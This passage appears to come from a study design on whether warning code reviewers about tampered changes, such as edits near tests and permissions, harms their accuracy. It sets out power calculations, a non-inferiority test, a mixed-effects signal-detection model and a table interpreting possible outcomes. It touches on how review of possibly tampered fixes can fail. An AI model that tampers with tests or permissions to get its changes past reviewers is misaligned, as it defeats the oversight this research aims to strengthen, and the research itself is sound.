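| 10 | 159 | 208 | 306 |
| 20 | 107 | 159 | 262 |
| 40 | 81 | 134 | 241 |

Recruiting more people helps more than giving each person more changes to review. With a correlation of 0.05, a group of fewer than 55 maintainers could never reach 80% power, however many changes they reviewed, because the number of maintainers required approaches 1,091 × 0.05 as the number of changes per maintainer (m) grows.

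At 15 minutes per change, the full experiment would take about 2,570 hours of reviewing. Few companies could spare that much time, so several might have to share the work. A smaller company could drop two of the groups, or settle for detecting only a bigger loss. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes only 29 maintainers per group. The company could also have everyone review some changes before they get any message, since Hemming and Taljaard note that such baseline measurements can add a lot of power. Having the same people work with and without the warning would reduce the reviewing time even more, but maintainers who got the warning first would still remember it in their later reviews.

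### Showing that the loss is small

A company that already wants to send the warning may be more interested in showing that it does little harm. Failing to find a significant loss doesn't show this, because a small experiment would probably fail to find one anyway. A *non-inferiority* test instead sets a margin, d, before the experiment starts. The margin is the largest loss the company would accept, and the test asks whether the data rule out a loss that large. Julious and Campbell's formula becomes:

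n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (d − (p₁ − p₂))²

Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points, or 30 extra wrong verdicts in every 1,000, and true accuracy is 80% with or without the warning. A one-sided test at the 5% level (z₁ = 1.645) then needs about 2,200 judgements per group, or 215 maintainers with the same design effect as before. Julious and Campbell follow the stricter convention of 2.5%, which raises the figures to about 2,790 judgements and 273 maintainers.

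The required number of judgements grows quickly if the warning does even slight harm. If the true harm is one point, the distance to the margin shrinks from three points to two, and the 5% test needs about 5,040 judgements per group before the correction. A company may therefore find it much easier to show that a warning does serious harm than to show that it is nearly harmless.

### The statistical model

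Accuracy is convenient for planning, but on an even mixture of sound and faulty fixes it can hide a change in the threshold. Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend analysing every individual verdict in one model that estimates d′ and c directly. For the clean changes, it would be:

z(chance of rejection) = −c + d′x + maintainer + change

The value of x is ½ for a faulty fix and −½ for a sound one, and each group has its own c and d′. For example, if c is 0.16 and d′ is 1.37, the right-hand side without its last two terms is about 0.52 for a faulty fix and −0.84 for a sound one, which corresponds to rejecting 70% of faulty fixes and 20% of sound ones.

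The last two terms make this a *mixed-effects* model. The maintainer term gives each person their own threshold and sensitivity, and the change term allows some changes to attract more rejections than others. The experimenters should also let the effect of the message vary from change to change, because a warning may cause more wrongful rejections when sound code looks odd. They can include the tampered changes by estimating a separate c and d′ for them in each group.

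The design effect accounts for differences between maintainers but not between changes, so the experimenters should simulate the whole experiment with this model before recruiting anyone. In Zloteanu and Vuorre's example, 106 people judged 40 videos each, and the plausible range for their average d′ still ran from −0.35 to 0.38. Differences between groups are easier to estimate, because a difficult change is difficult for every group.

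The model can also show whether an effect is too small to matter. Zloteanu and Vuorre treat differences in d′ of less than 0.1 as practically zero, but they chose that figure only as an illustration. For a maintainer with no leaning either way, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77% corresponds to a fall in d′ of about 0.2, so a company with a margin of three percentage points could use 0.2 instead.

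### What the results would mean

Unless the table mentions another group, it compares the watch group with the neutral group.

| Main task on clean changes | What else happens | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| d′ falls | Maintainers find fewer bugs everywhere | Watching takes attention from the main task |
| d′ stays the same and c falls | They reject more sound fixes and more faulty ones | They need less evidence to reject, or everything looks worse to them |
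| d′ hardly changes | They find more bugs near tests and permissions, and fewer elsewhere | They look in different places |
| d′ stays the same | They spot more tampering but judge the tampered fixes no better | Spotting a trick doesn't tell them whether the fix works |
| d′ rises | They test more of their own assumptions | Suspicion improves their reasoning |
| d′ is equally high in both groups and lower with no instruction | They take longer in both groups | Any request for care would have helped |
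| Accuracy stays the same | Their confidence rises | Finding no tampering reassures them too much |
| d′ or c changes only in the first few reviews | They also report less tampering later on | The instruction wears off |

Several of these could happen at once and cancel out. Suspicion might help maintainers catch bugs they can test for, while watching for tampering makes them overlook others, leaving d′ unchanged. The location of the bugs and the time spent on each file would help reveal this. The 24 reviews would not show whether an effect wears off over months, so the company would have to test the same people again later.

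If d′ falls in the watch group but not in the group that also got the reminder, the company should check how much tampering the reminder group caught. Reviewers in that group may have protected their main judgement by ignoring the warning, in which case they will have caught no more tampering than the neutral group. If they caught as much as the watch group, the company can avoid the drop in d′ by adding the one-sentence reminder to its message.
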